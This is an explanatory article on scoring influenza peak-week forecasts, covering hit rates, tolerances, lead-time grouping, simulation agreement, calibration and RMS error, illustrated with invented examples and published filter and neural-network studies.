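Without an agreed rule, it can be hard to say whether a forecast was right. *A systematic review of studies on forecasting the dynamics of influenza outbreaks* describes a model that retrospectively placed the peak of the 1968–69 influenza pandemic within a four-day peak period for 32% of cities, a stricter test than the one-week rule. The review also lists as reasonably good a forecast that the 2009 pandemic would peak in the United States in week 42. CDC reported the peak in the second week of October. If that means October 11 to 17, the forecast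 was one week late and would be a hit under the one-week rule. If it means October 4 to 10, the forecast was two weeks late and would be a miss.

### What happens when the window is wider?

Under this rule, a forecast that is one week off counts the same as an exact one, and a forecast that is two weeks off counts the same as one that is ten weeks off.

A wider tolerance can raise a hit rate but never lower it, because every forecast within one week of the peak is also within two. Hit rates are therefore difficult to compare between studies that use different tolerances. Comparisons within a study may depend less on the tolerance. Shaman and colleagues repeated their comparison of humidity data with several tolerances and reached the same conclusions each time.

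Reis and Shaman took the highest point of the average curve as the predicted peak. Just over 68% of their forecasts were within one week of the observed peak when the predicted peak was one week away, and 81% were within two weeks when the predicted peak was two weeks away.

Both the window and the lead time changed, so the increase of 13 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of the wider window alone. Forecasts usually become less accurate at longer lead times, so the share within one week was probably below 68% when the predicted peak was two weeks away. If so, widening the window at that lead time added more than 13 points. Measuring the window's effect would require both hit rates at the same lead time.

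### What would a forecast without skill score?

A hit rate means little unless we know how often a forecaster could be right without knowing anything about the current season. Suppose peaks are spread evenly over 12 weeks and the forecaster names the same week every year. A one-week tolerance covers three weeks, so the forecast is a hit 3/12 = 25% of the time, as long as the chosen week is not the first or last of the 12. With a two-week tolerance, a guess near the middle is a hit 5/12 = 42% of the time. If only the exact week counts, the forecast is a hit 1/12 = 8% of the time.

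How much skill a hit rate represents therefore depends on the range of possible peak weeks. In the data behind *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries*, peaks spanned 20 weeks in the northern temperate zone and 10 weeks in the southern. If peaks were spread evenly over those weeks, a fixed guess would be right 15% of the time in the north and 30% in the south. Where an epidemic can peak in any week of the year, it would be right 6% of the time. Hit rates in the study's tropical countries never exceeded 50%, but a rate of 40% there could still represent more skill than 50% in the south.

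Real peaks also cluster, which makes them easier to guess. For RSV, Reis and Shaman reported that forecasting the historical average peak week would miss by only about 1.5 weeks on average. If those misses follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.9 weeks. With misses rounded to the nearest week, the historical average would then be within one week of the peak about 58% of the time and within two weeks about 82%.

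This calculation is rough, since the real misses may not follow a bell curve. But it suggests that the model's 68% was only a modest improvement and that its 81% was no improvement. Reis and Shaman did find that their model had a smaller average error than the historical average more than two weeks before the predicted peak, but they compared only the half of the forecasts in which the simulations agreed most closely.

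In Hong Kong, the date of the peak is much harder to guess from the calendar, so Yang and colleagues needed a different comparison. They recorded the number of weeks from start to peak for 44 epidemics of individual influenza strains and for 19 epidemics in the data for all strains combined. In every week when ILI+ was above a threshold, they made a simple forecast by drawing one of these durations at random, and they repeated the draw 100 times. A forecast counted as correct if it was within one week of the observed peak. Both filters they tested were clearly more accurate than the random draws.

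The random draws had one small advantage in the comparison because they came from the whole study period and so included the duration of the epidemic that Yang and colleagues were forecasting.

Always predicting the best single duration from past seasons can be more accurate than drawing a duration at random. Suppose that epidemics have peaked 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 weeks after they started, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Always predicting 5 weeks will be within one week of the actual peak 80% of the time. Drawing at random from the same record will be within one week only 66% of the time, because the draw sometimes produces an unusual duration. Beating random draws shows that the filters had some skill, but the best single duration would have been a harder test. Neither method takes account of whether cases are currently rising or falling.

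### Measuring the miss in weeks

The simplest way to keep the size of a miss is to record the absolute error, the number of weeks between the predicted and observed peaks:

Absolute error = |p̂ − p|

*Optimal multi-source forecasting of seasonal influenza* calls this the peak week error and pairs it with a peak magnitude error, |ĥ − h|/h. Researchers usually average the absolute error over many forecasts. *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* used this average to compare 21 forecasting methods.

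The table shows how it can disagree with the hit rate, using three invented forecasters who each forecast four seasons.

| Forecaster | Misses (weeks) | Hit rate | Mean absolute error (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 75% | 2.5 |

A has the best hit rate, but B's average error is half of A's. B and C have the same hit rate, although C once missed by ten weeks. C's other three forecasts were exact, so that miss accounts for all of its mean error, and reporting only the mean would hide the exact forecasts. C's median error is zero, so reporting only the median would hide the miss.

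The measure can also change which week a forecaster should name. The median of the forecast distribution gives the smallest expected absolute error, according to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. In the example with ten simulations, weeks 1 and 2 both have an expected error of 1.5 weeks, but week 2 has a 60% chance of being a hit and week 1 has only a 40% chance. Week 51 also has a 40% chance, but its expected error is 1.9 weeks. Researchers should therefore say which measure they had in mind when they chose how to summarize their simulations.

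Absolute error and hit rate often agree. Shaman and colleagues compared four ways of using humidity data and ranked them by absolute error for each place and week, from 1 (best) to 4. For the peak week, the average ranks were 2.33 and 2.34 for the two methods that used average humidity in the forecast, 2.45 for recorded humidity and 2.88 for no humidity data. Leaving out humidity also reduced the hit rate at lead times of one to four weeks. However, ranks don't show how much the errors differ. A method gets the same rank whether its error is one week smaller than the next best method's or ten weeks smaller.

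Absolute error does not show whether a forecast was early or late. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) tested a neural network whose training included the equations of an epidemic model. In its ten-week forecasts for the 2023–24 season, the network always put the peak too late, by up to four weeks. A hit rate would count some of these forecasts as misses but would not show that all of them were late. A forecaster who knew this could try to correct the error, and a hospital could plan for a surge earlier than forecast.

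The signed error, p̂ − p, is positive for a late forecast and negative for an early one. Its average can be misleading by itself, because a forecast four weeks early and another four weeks late average to zero. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) is a useful example because it reports both signed and absolute errors for the timing and height of the peak. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026), a study of hospitals in Santiago, Chile, measures the signed error in days, which can distinguish a forecast two days late from one six days late.

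## How does accuracy change as the peak approaches?

Forecasts of the peak week usually become more accurate during a season, because each week adds data about the epidemic. To measure the improvement, an evaluator has to group the forecasts by the calendar week in which they were made, the number of weeks to the observed peak, or the number of weeks to the predicted peak.

The best way to group forecasts depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Grouping by calendar week shows how far to trust a forecast made in, for example, mid-December. Grouping by time to the observed peak shows how early a method can recognize that a peak is coming. Grouping by time to the predicted peak shows how often forecasters are right when they say the peak is three weeks away. An official who has just received a forecast can use only the first and third groupings, because the observed peak is not yet known.

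### The same forecasts grouped in three ways

The table below shows the predicted peak weeks in twelve invented forecasts for two cities. "Miss" marks a prediction more than one week from the observed peak.

| Forecast week | City A (peaked in week 1) | City B (peaked in week 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 52 (miss) |
| 51 | 52 | 52 (miss) |
| 52 | 1 | 1 (miss) |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

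Half the forecasts from weeks 50 to 52 were right, and all those from week 1 onward were right. The next table groups the same forecasts by lead time instead of calendar week.

| Weeks until the peak | Hits, counting to the observed peak | Hits, counting to the predicted peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 0 of 3 | no forecasts |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | no forecasts |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 7 |
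| 0 | 1 of 1 | no forecasts |
| Peak already past | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Measuring lead time to the observed peak makes the method look perfect from three weeks out, because it puts the three misses at longer lead times, where most readers expect errors. All three came from city B, where the forecaster predicted a peak one or two weeks away when it was four to six weeks away. Measuring to the predicted peak instead groups these false alarms with the other short-range forecasts, and the hit rate for a peak predicted one week ahead falls to 5/7, or 71%. An official in city B who heard in week 51 that the peak was a week away should have relied on the 71% figure.

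The same thing happened with real forecasts in Hong Kong. When Yang and colleagues measured lead time to the predicted peak, their forecasts for Hong Kong were less accurate than those for New York City. The gap disappeared when they measured it to the observed peak, which is known only afterward, and from three weeks before that peak the Hong Kong forecasts were at least as accurate as New York's. Epidemics in Hong Kong often have several crests, so the model probably predicted many peaks at crests that turned out not to be the highest.

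Readers who compare graphs from different papers also need to check what a negative lead time means. In both studies led by Yang and colleagues, a lead time of −2 means the predicted peak was two weeks before the forecast. In Shaman and Kandula's paper, negative numbers mean the predicted peak is still to come.

### How accurate were the six filters?

Yang and colleagues compared six filters in US cities, grouping the forecasts by calendar week and by predicted lead time. When grouped by calendar week, forecasts from all the filters became more accurate closer to the week in which most cities peaked. The particle filters were more accurate before the peak and the ensemble filters were more accurate after it, especially in seasons with several outbreaks, such as 2004–05.

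The results by predicted lead time were similar. The table shows average hit rates, with ranges in parentheses.

| Predicted peak | Particle filters | Ensemble filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 weeks ahead | 57% (41–72%) | 49% (37–63%) |
| 2 to 6 weeks in the past | 60% (52–66%) | 69% (44–90%) |

The ranges seem to run from the lowest to the highest hit rate among the filters and lead times in each group, and they overlap a great deal. Some of the particle filters' results for future peaks were below the ensemble filters' average, and some of the ensemble filters' results for past peaks were below the particle filters' average.

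Yang and colleagues reported that both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.016 and p = 0.011). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the six filters forecast the same epidemics and each filter's results at neighboring lead times are closely related. The researchers described the filters' overall accuracy as comparable.

The filters differed most in accuracy close to the peak. One of the two particle filters that repeatedly search the whole record was right 70% of the time when it put the peak one week ahead or one week ago. The other five filters averaged 47%.

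These figures leave out forecasts that put the peak in the current week, most of which were made early in the season. In many October simulations, the virus may not yet be able to spread. If infections decline from the forecast week onward, the simulated curve is highest at its first point, and the computer records the current week as the peak even though the model does not yet predict an epidemic. Counting these forecasts would have mixed false peaks in October with correct ones in January.

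If a study leaves out every forecast that the peak is happening now, an official can't learn from its results how far to trust such a forecast. Later studies kept some or all of these forecasts. In Hong Kong, 51% of the particle filter's forecasts of a current peak were right. *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries* removed a forecast only if its most common prediction was that no outbreak would occur. This rule is more precise because it removes the empty forecasts of early autumn and keeps those made at the height of an epidemic.

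### Why score forecasts made after the peak?

Forecasts made after the peak still need scoring because a second, larger peak may follow, or the model may predict one that never comes. In 2004–05, New York City had three overlapping outbreaks. Three weeks after the largest peak, the two filters that search the whole record still missed it and greatly overestimated the size of the outbreak, while the other four identified it correctly. In 2007–08, when the city had a single clear peak, all six filters predicted it more than three weeks ahead.

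Even so, forecasts are much more accurate once the predicted peak is in the past. For the particle filter in Hong Kong, the hit rate was 37% for peaks one to three weeks ahead and 73% for peaks one or two weeks in the past.

An average over the whole season therefore makes a method look better at giving warning than it is, and it can also favor the wrong method. In the invented season from earlier sections, Shaman and Kandula's schedule produces 9 forecasts up to and including the peak week and 11 after it. Suppose method A is right 40% of the time in the first 9 and 80% of the time in the other 11, while method B is right 30% and 95% of the time. The overall hit rates are 62% for A and 66% for B. B has the better average, but a hospital that needs time to prepare would want A, which is right more often up to the peak.

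### Agreement among the simulations

Forecasts with the same lead time differ in reliability, and one way to tell them apart is to check how close together the simulated peaks are. If nearly all the simulations peak within a week of one another, few other outcomes are consistent with the model and the data so far. The single predicted week is much less informative when the peaks are scattered from December to March.

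The usual measure of agreement is the variance of the predicted peak weeks. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the variance fell for the three ensemble filters, whether the predicted peak was ten weeks ahead or five weeks in the past. For the particle filters, the pattern was clear only up to three weeks ahead.

They suggested that this was because the particle filters used 10,000 simulations instead of 300 and so may have included more outliers. A few outliers can greatly increase the variance. If 90% of simulations peak in week 1 and the other 10% peak ten weeks later, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. If the simulations are spread evenly over five consecutive weeks, the variance is only 2. Judged by variance, the first forecast is much less certain, although 90% of its simulations peak in the same week.

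Yang and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, the share of simulations that predict the most common peak week. In the example, this share is 90% for the first forecast and 20% for the second. Forecasts with a higher share were more accurate for all six filters, for peaks from nine weeks ahead to five weeks in the past.

In Hong Kong, forecasts for individual influenza strains generally became more accurate as more simulations agreed on the peak week, but the share that agreed was not the probability of being right. For peaks one to three weeks ahead, the highest accuracy was 93% for H3N2, 53% for influenza B and 43% for H1N1. The H3N2 figure came from forecasts in which 80–90% of the simulations predicted the same week. All the simulations use the same model, so if the model is wrong about a strain, they can agree on the wrong week.

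Making the simulations agree more closely is therefore also an improvement only if they gather around the right week. Pei and Shaman (2017), in *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks*, checked this for a new correction method. They made small changes to the simulations, observed how the resulting errors grew over a week, and used that growth to correct the estimated number of susceptible people and the virus's maximum reproductive number. In 95 US cities, the correction narrowed the spread of predicted peak weeks. For predicted lead times of one to six weeks, it also increased the share of simulations that peaked within a week of the observed peak, so the closer agreement was justified.

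Pei and Shaman also found that when the simulations agreed on the peak week, forecasts of the peak's height and the outbreak's total size were more accurate too. This relationship was clearer at short lead times. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern for height in Hong Kong. A health department could therefore use agreement on timing as a rough guide to how much to trust the rest of the forecast.

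### Turning past hit rates into a probability

Agreement becomes more useful when forecasters turn it into a probability, which they can do with a table of past hit rates.

1. The researchers replay past seasons and record each forecast's predicted lead time, the variance of its simulated peak weeks and whether it was a hit.
2. They put forecasts with similar lead times and variances into the same cell of a table and calculate the hit rate in each cell.
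3. When a new forecast comes out, they find the cell it belongs to and use the hit rate there as its expected accuracy.

Suppose a new forecast predicts a peak in four weeks, and its cell contains 500 past forecasts, 300 of which were within one week of the observed peak. The forecaster can then report a 60% chance that the peak will come in three to five weeks. Shaman and Kandula use the same 60% as an illustration and add a 50% chance that the peak will be within 25% of 2,912 influenza cases per 100,000 patient visits.

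The resulting probability covers only the three weeks around the predicted peak. The other 40% is not broken down by week, so a hospital cannot tell whether the main risk is an early peak or a late one.

### Forecasts that stay the same for several weeks

Shaman and Kandula asked whether a forecast is also more reliable if it has not changed for some time. In 2014–15, for example, forecasts for Cary, North Carolina, shifted considerably from week to week, while those for Indianapolis stayed similar. They defined a forecast's streak as the number of consecutive weeks in which the predicted timing of the peak had stayed the same to within one week. For peak intensity, the limit was 25%.

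A long streak of matching forecasts might be a good sign because each new observation could have changed the forecast but did not. However, forecasts made a week apart share almost all their data, so six matching forecasts are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. A forecaster who names the same calendar week all season has the longest possible streak but may have no skill.

To test the idea, Shaman and Kandula forecast ten past seasons in 95 cities and 50 states, using 16 combinations of model and filter. They divided the forecasts into ten parts, built the table of hit rates from nine, and used it to look up the expected accuracy of each forecast in the tenth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once. This procedure, called tenfold cross-validation, ensures that no forecast contributes to its own expected accuracy.

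They then compared tables based on variance, on streak and on both. One test was the rank correlation between expected accuracy and the actual error in weeks, which should be negative because forecasts with higher expected accuracy should have smaller errors. Another was the difference in average expected accuracy between correct and incorrect forecasts.

| Information in the table | Correlation with the error | Difference, all forecasts (percentage points) | Difference, forecasts before the peak (percentage points) |
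|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −0.639 | 30.17 | 8.62 |
| Streak | −0.599 | 29.03 | 4.48 |
| Both | −0.661 | 32.64 | 9.64 |

Using both the variance and the streak was best on every measure, but the gain over variance alone was small. Before the peak, adding the streak increased the difference by about one percentage point.

The fall from 32.64 to 9.64 points matters more. Most of the method's apparent ability to separate good forecasts from bad ones came from forecasts made after the peak, which are easy to recognize as reliable. Before the peak, expected accuracy averaged 34.28% for correct forecasts and 24.63% for wrong ones. An official would have found it hard to act on such a small difference. For peak intensity, the difference before the peak was only 3 or 4 points.

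The same figures give an idea of how much an average over the whole season flatters the forecasts. Over all forecasts, the average expected accuracy was 64.61% for the correct ones and 31.97% for the wrong ones. If expected accuracy matches actual accuracy on average, the overall hit rate h must satisfy

h = 0.6461 × h + 0.3197 × (1 − h)

This gives h = 47% for the whole season. The same calculation gives 27%, about 20 percentage points lower, for forecasts made before the peak, when a warning would have been useful.

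These averages include many forecasts made far ahead or with little agreement. The best groups, forecasts with a long streak and low variance, did much better. Their expected accuracy reached 85% for peaks one to three weeks away and 62% for peaks four to six weeks away.

### Are the probabilities right?

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. Of the forecasts that give a 60% chance of the peak falling in a given three-week period, about 60% should be right. To check this, an evaluator groups forecasts by stated probability and calculates the hit rate in each group. On a graph of hit rate against stated probability, calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

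The expected accuracy of Shaman and Kandula's forecasts was close to their observed accuracy. For example, both were about 60% for the group of forecasts with a streak of six weeks, a predicted peak one to three weeks away, and simulated peak weeks with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 weeks.

This was probably an easier test than a new season would be. Shaman and Kandula described splitting up individual forecasts rather than whole seasons, so the table may already have contained information about the winters in the test.

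Shaman and Kandula thought it would take decades to check calibration on new seasons. With 100 independent forecasts that each had a 60% chance of being right, the observed hit rate would typically differ from 60% by about 5 percentage points through luck. With 20 forecasts, it would differ by about 11. A single winter produces thousands of forecasts, but they are far from independent.

To be useful, forecast probabilities also need to be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharp probabilities are often well above or below the average. Someone who attached a probability of 47% to every forecast in Shaman and Kandula's study would have been calibrated over the season as a whole, but officials could not have used those probabilities to tell a reliable forecast from a poor one. Shaman and Kandula compare this to giving a 50% chance of heads for every coin toss.

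### Does this work in other climates?

Most of these results come from US cities, where influenza arrives every winter. *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries* tested a similar method on national data from 46 temperate countries and 18 tropical or subtropical ones.

In the temperate countries, more than 50% of forecasts were right when the predicted peak was four weeks away, and more than 75% were right when it was one week away. The results were less encouraging when the researchers counted weeks to the observed peak instead.

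| Forecast made | Hit rate in temperate countries |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks before the observed peak | 4.8% |
| 4 weeks before | 36.7% |
| 3 weeks before | 47.3% |
| 2 weeks before | 54.4% |
| 1 week before | 53.6% |
| In the peak week | 55.4% |
| 1 week after | 70.9% |
| 2 weeks after | 80.2% |

Accuracy rose quickly until two weeks before the peak, then barely changed until the peak had passed. A rising curve alone was apparently not enough to distinguish a peak one week away from one several weeks away. Data from the first week of decline improved accuracy more than data from the last two weeks of growth.

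One week before the peak, the hit rate was 53.6% when counting to the observed peak but over 75% when counting to the predicted peak. Part of the difference arises because forecasts of no outbreak count as misses in the table but are left out of the other figure. The rest probably comes from forecasts that put the peak too late. If a forecaster one week before the real peak predicts that it is four weeks away, the error appears at one week in the table but at four weeks when the evaluator counts to the predicted peak. Late predictions may therefore have made the observed-peak figures look worse here, whereas early false alarms made them look better in the invented example.

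In the tropical countries, accuracy did not exceed 50% at any predicted lead time, even after the predicted peak. The odds of a correct forecast were 0.123 times those in temperate countries. If a temperate forecast has a 75% chance of being correct (odds of 3 to 1), a tropical one has a 27% chance. When lead time was measured to the observed peak instead, accuracy after the peak was above 70%, so the model usually identified a real peak once it had passed. But it also predicted an outbreak in 44% of the cases in which none occurred.

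Agreement among simulations was also a less useful guide to accuracy in tropical countries. In temperate countries, accuracy fell slightly as the variance of the predicted peak weeks increased, and the predicted ranges for the peak week were, if anything, wider than necessary, especially several weeks ahead. In tropical countries, variance had no clear relationship with accuracy and the ranges rarely included the observed peak, so a forecaster could not have used the table method to identify the reliable forecasts.

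The SIRS model may not be worth the extra effort in the tropics. The researchers compared it with a simpler method that finds past periods resembling the current one and assumes that events will unfold the same way. The SIRS model predicted the timing of the peak slightly better in temperate countries. In the tropics, the two methods were about equally accurate before the peak, and the simpler one was slightly better afterwards.

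These problems do not affect every warm place equally, since agreement was a useful guide in Hong Kong. The 64-country comparison suggested that data from many tropical countries may be noisier than Hong Kong's.

More recent results from Hong Kong are better still. In *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, Yuan, Lau and colleagues (2025) made retrospective forecasts for January 1999 to December 2019, using a model in which temperature and humidity affect transmission. Forecasts of the highest week in the next three months were right to within one week 78% of the time when the predicted peak was one week away and 57% of the time when it was four weeks away. The 2015 study had reported 37% for peaks one to three weeks away.

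Climate probably explains only part of this increase. The earlier model forecast 40 weeks ahead, which left many more weeks in which it could wrongly predict a peak. Yuan and colleagues also counted a forecast as correct if it predicted no epidemic and none occurred. Over all lead times, their best model was right about 62% of the time in the three-month test, compared with 57% for a basic version without climate and 58% for a purely statistical model. They tried 432 combinations of settings for each version of the epidemic model and kept the best performer over the study period, so some of the five-point gain over the basic version could be due to luck.

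The model's probabilities for the peak week were still overconfident. Yuan and colleagues suspected this was because Hong Kong can have zero, one or two epidemics within six months, so the likely peak weeks may form separate clusters.

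## What does RMS error measure, and why can it disagree with peak correctness?

A hit rate depends only on where the predicted curve is highest. The root-mean-square (RMS) error compares the whole predicted curve with the observed one. If y<sub>t</sub> is the observed value in week t, ŷ<sub>t</sub> is the predicted value and n is the number of weeks, then

RMS error = √( Σ(ŷ<sub>t</sub> − y<sub>t</sub>)² / n )

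To calculate RMS error, the evaluator squares each week's error, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is in the same units as the data. For the forecast of the invented season in the first section, the RMS error over weeks 51 to 5 is 0.42 percentage points.

### Four forecasts of one epidemic

Suppose an epidemic doubles every week until its fourth week, then halves every week. The table compares it with four forecasts.

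| Week of the epidemic | Observed | One week late | Flat line | Double height | Half height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 31.4 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 31.4 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 31.4 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 31.4 | 160 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 31.4 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 31.4 | 40 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 20 | 31.4 | 20 | 5 |

The errors of the late forecast are −5, −10, −20, −40, 40, 20 and 10. Their squares add up to 4,225 and average 604, and the square root of that average, the RMS error, is 24.6. The next table gives the RMS error for all four forecasts, along with the mean absolute error (the average size of the weekly errors).

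| Forecast | Peak within one week? | RMS error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half height | Yes | 19.5 | 15.7 |
| Flat line | No peak | 22.9 | 18.8 |
| One week late | Yes | 24.6 | 20.7 |
| Double height | Yes | 38.9 | 31.4 |

The flat line comes second, although it is the only forecast that predicts no peak. It has an unfair advantage because its value, 31.4, is the average of the seven observed values, which nobody could have known in advance. But even without hindsight, a flat forecast can score better than one that predicts a peak. *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts* (Srivastava, Singh and Lee, 2022) describes one model that predicts every surge but overestimates its size, and another that always predicts that cases will stay at their current level. The mean absolute error can favor the second model, even though only the first gives any warning of a surge.

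Something similar happened in real forecasts of ILI in the southeastern United States. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* trained neural networks and other models on roughly the first 70% of three years of weekly data and tested them on the rest. The table shows six of the models. ARIMA is a classical statistical method, and the others are neural networks, some of which include equations for how an epidemic develops.

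| Model | RMS error (percentage points) | Average error in peak timing |
|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.93 | 0 weeks |
| KAN-ODEs | 2.09 | 28 weeks late |
| ARIMA | 2.16 | 28 weeks late |
| EARTH | 2.19 | 28 weeks late |
| LSTM | 2.24 | 3 weeks late |
| LatentODE | 2.28 | 28 weeks late |

EpiNode, the model the researchers proposed, was best on both measures. The other five models had almost the same RMS error, but LSTM's timing error averaged 3 weeks and the other four averaged 28 weeks. LSTM was still unreliable because its timing error had a standard deviation of 12 weeks between runs. The four models that were 28 weeks late also put the peak 5 to 6 percentage points too low, so their forecasts were probably close to flat, and the highest point of a nearly flat curve is a poor guide to when an epidemic will peak.

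On one set of artificial data, LSTM's average timing error was zero and EpiNode predicted the peak two time steps late, but LSTM's RMS error was almost seven times EpiNode's.

### Why a late peak is so costly

RMS error penalizes a shifted peak twice. The late forecast is 40 too low in the week of the real peak and 40 too high in the following week, and these two weeks account for 76% of its total squared error. The flat line misses the real peak but doesn't predict a false one.

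A forecast with exactly the right height and shape has an RMS error of 36.4 if it is two weeks late and 41.8 if it is three weeks late. Predicting zero cases every week gives 38.9, so the forecast that is three weeks late scores worse than one with no epidemic at all. At four weeks late, the error falls back to 36.4 because the forecast peak is now outside the seven weeks. An evaluator therefore can't determine from RMS error how late a forecast was.

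Squaring also gives the largest weeks the most influence. In the double-height and half-height forecasts, the peak week is one of seven but contributes 60% of the squared error. Lauer and colleagues point out that weeks near the peak are both larger and more variable, so a model's errors there are usually larger too. This emphasis can be useful, since hospitals are under the most pressure in those weeks. But a method that forecasts the autumn well may still get a poor score because of two or three weeks in January.

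RMS error also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. The double-height forecast has twice the error of the half-height one. All six filters that Yang and colleagues compared in 2014 seemed to overestimate the size of the outbreak in forecasts made close to the peak. Such a forecast could have the right peak week and still have a very large RMS error.

A forecaster who wants a low RMS error should also flatten the curve when the timing is uncertain, and flatten it more as the uncertainty grows. Suppose the forecaster knows that the epidemic will reach 80 but thinks weeks 4 and 5 are equally likely for the peak. Forecasting the peak in one of those weeks gives an RMS error of 0 if the week is right and 24.6 if it is wrong, so the average squared error is 302. Forecasting the average of the two curves gives an RMS error of 12.3 in either case, and a squared error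 of 151. But the averaged curve reaches only 60, even though the forecaster knows the epidemic will reach 80.

### Error of fit and error of forecast

RMS error can measure how far a model is from the observations used to fit it, or how far its forecasts are from observations in later weeks.

In the filter example from the second section, the simulations predicted an ILI+ of 400, the observed value was 500 and the corrected estimate was 467. The error of forecast for that week was 100, but the error of fit was 33. If the researchers had assumed an observation error variance of 1,000 instead of 5,000, the filter would have moved the estimate to 491 and the error of fit would have been 9, but the error of forecast would still have been 100. A filter that copied every observation would have an error of fit of zero.

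Lauer and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating forecasts only on observations not used to fit the model. The main table in Yang and colleagues' comparison reports errors of fit, averaged over all cities and seasons. The table below combines these errors, in influenza patients per 100,000 visits, with other results from the same runs. The best runs are the 10% with the lowest RMS errors, and the worst are the 10% with the highest.

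| Filter | Mean RMS error of fit | Correlation with observed curve | Share of best runs | Share of worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adjustment Kalman filter | 112.5 | 0.989 | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Rank histogram filter | 117.6 | 0.990 | 19.0% | 4.9% |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 126.3 | 0.991 | 28.7% | 5.4% |
| Basic particle filter | 154.5 | 0.985 | 12.4% | about 13% |
| Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo | 245.0 | 0.966 | not given | 34.0% |
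| Iterated filtering | 253.5 | 0.966 | not given | 34.1% |

The last two filters, which search the whole record many times, had about twice the RMS error of the ensemble filters. Correlation hardly shows this difference, because all six curves rise and fall at roughly the same times as the data. A simulated curve at half the observed height throughout would still have a correlation of 1 with the data.

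The paper is inconsistent about which filter fitted best. In the discussion, Yang and colleagues wrote that the ensemble Kalman filter had a smaller RMS error than the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). But in their table, the adjustment filter has the smaller average error overall and in each of the seven seasons. A few extreme runs can't explain this, because their test compares averages and should favor the same filter as the table.

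The ensemble Kalman filter does better than the adjustment filter on the correlations and on the shares of best and worst runs, which matches the discussion. The two columns in the table may have been switched, which would explain the contradiction, but this is only a guess. The contradiction does not affect the large gap between these two filters and the two that search the whole record.

Larger epidemics also produce larger average errors. The adjustment filter's error was 163 in 2003–04 and 75 in 2006–07, but this does not show that it fitted the second season twice as well. Seventeen cities in Texas, Arizona and Oklahoma accounted for about half of the worst runs. Those cities often had unusually high ILI+ or several peaks, and either could have increased the error.

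### Why the best fit did not give the best forecasts

Yang and colleagues found that the filters with the best fit did not necessarily make the best forecasts. The three particle filters had the largest fitting errors but were slightly more accurate than the ensemble filters at predicting the week of a future peak. The cities that were hardest to fit were not consistently the hardest to forecast either.

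The researchers reported one comparison of RMS errors for predicted curves, for New York City in 2007–08, a season with a single clear peak. The average error was 331 for the particle filters and 439 for the ensemble filters. In the fitting runs for the same season, averaged over all cities, the particle filters' errors were more than twice as large as the ensemble filters'. The New York result is weak evidence by itself because it covers one city in one season and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), but it agrees with the results for the peak week.

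A likely reason is that the ensemble filters can change the model's parameters every week. If news coverage of influenza leads more people to search for symptoms, Google Flu Trends may suddenly rise more than infections do. A filter can match this rise by making the simulated virus more infectious. This reduces the error of fit, but the forecast then starts from the wrong parameters and may predict too large an epidemic.

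The two filters that search the whole record are less able to do this. Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps the parameters fixed throughout each simulation, and iterated filtering changes them very little during its last search. These filters fit a noisy season less closely, but an odd week probably affects their forecasts less.

This explanation is incomplete, because the basic particle filter also adjusts its parameters every week and was also somewhat better before the peak. Yang and colleagues found that parameter estimates were sometimes biased during difficult outbreaks (for example, the estimated infectious period was too long), but this did not seem to harm short-range predictions.

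Neural networks can also fit data well but forecast poorly, even when the data contain no noise. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* trained two kinds of network on the first 20% of an artificial epidemic. Both matched the training data almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest, which can happen because many different curves pass through the same few early points.

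### Seasons with several peaks

The difference between following data and predicting them is clearest in seasons with more than one peak, such as 2010–11 in Arizona, when two different strains caused two outbreaks. The rank histogram filter and the basic particle filter reproduced both peaks most closely, and the other two ensemble filters reproduced them to some extent. The two filters that search the whole record produced a single peak between the two real ones, when influenza was relatively low.

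The SIRS model has only one strain, so it cannot easily produce a second peak soon after the first. The first outbreak leaves the model with too few susceptible people for cases to grow, so it predicts a continuing decline. In reality, many people may still be susceptible to the second strain.

When cases start to rise again, the filter can match the increase by raising its estimate of how many people are susceptible or how infectious the virus is, until each case in the model leads to more than one other. A filter that does this quickly will fit both peaks and have a low RMS error. But a forecast made between the two outbreaks would probably have shown influenza fading away, without the second peak that appears in the fitted curve.

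Seasons like this also change which filter looks best, and an average over all seasons hides the change. In 2010–11, the rank histogram filter had the lowest average error of fit, 143. The basic particle filter and the adjustment filter were almost equal, at 170 and 171, although in 2003–04 the basic particle filter's error had been 70% larger than the adjustment filter's.

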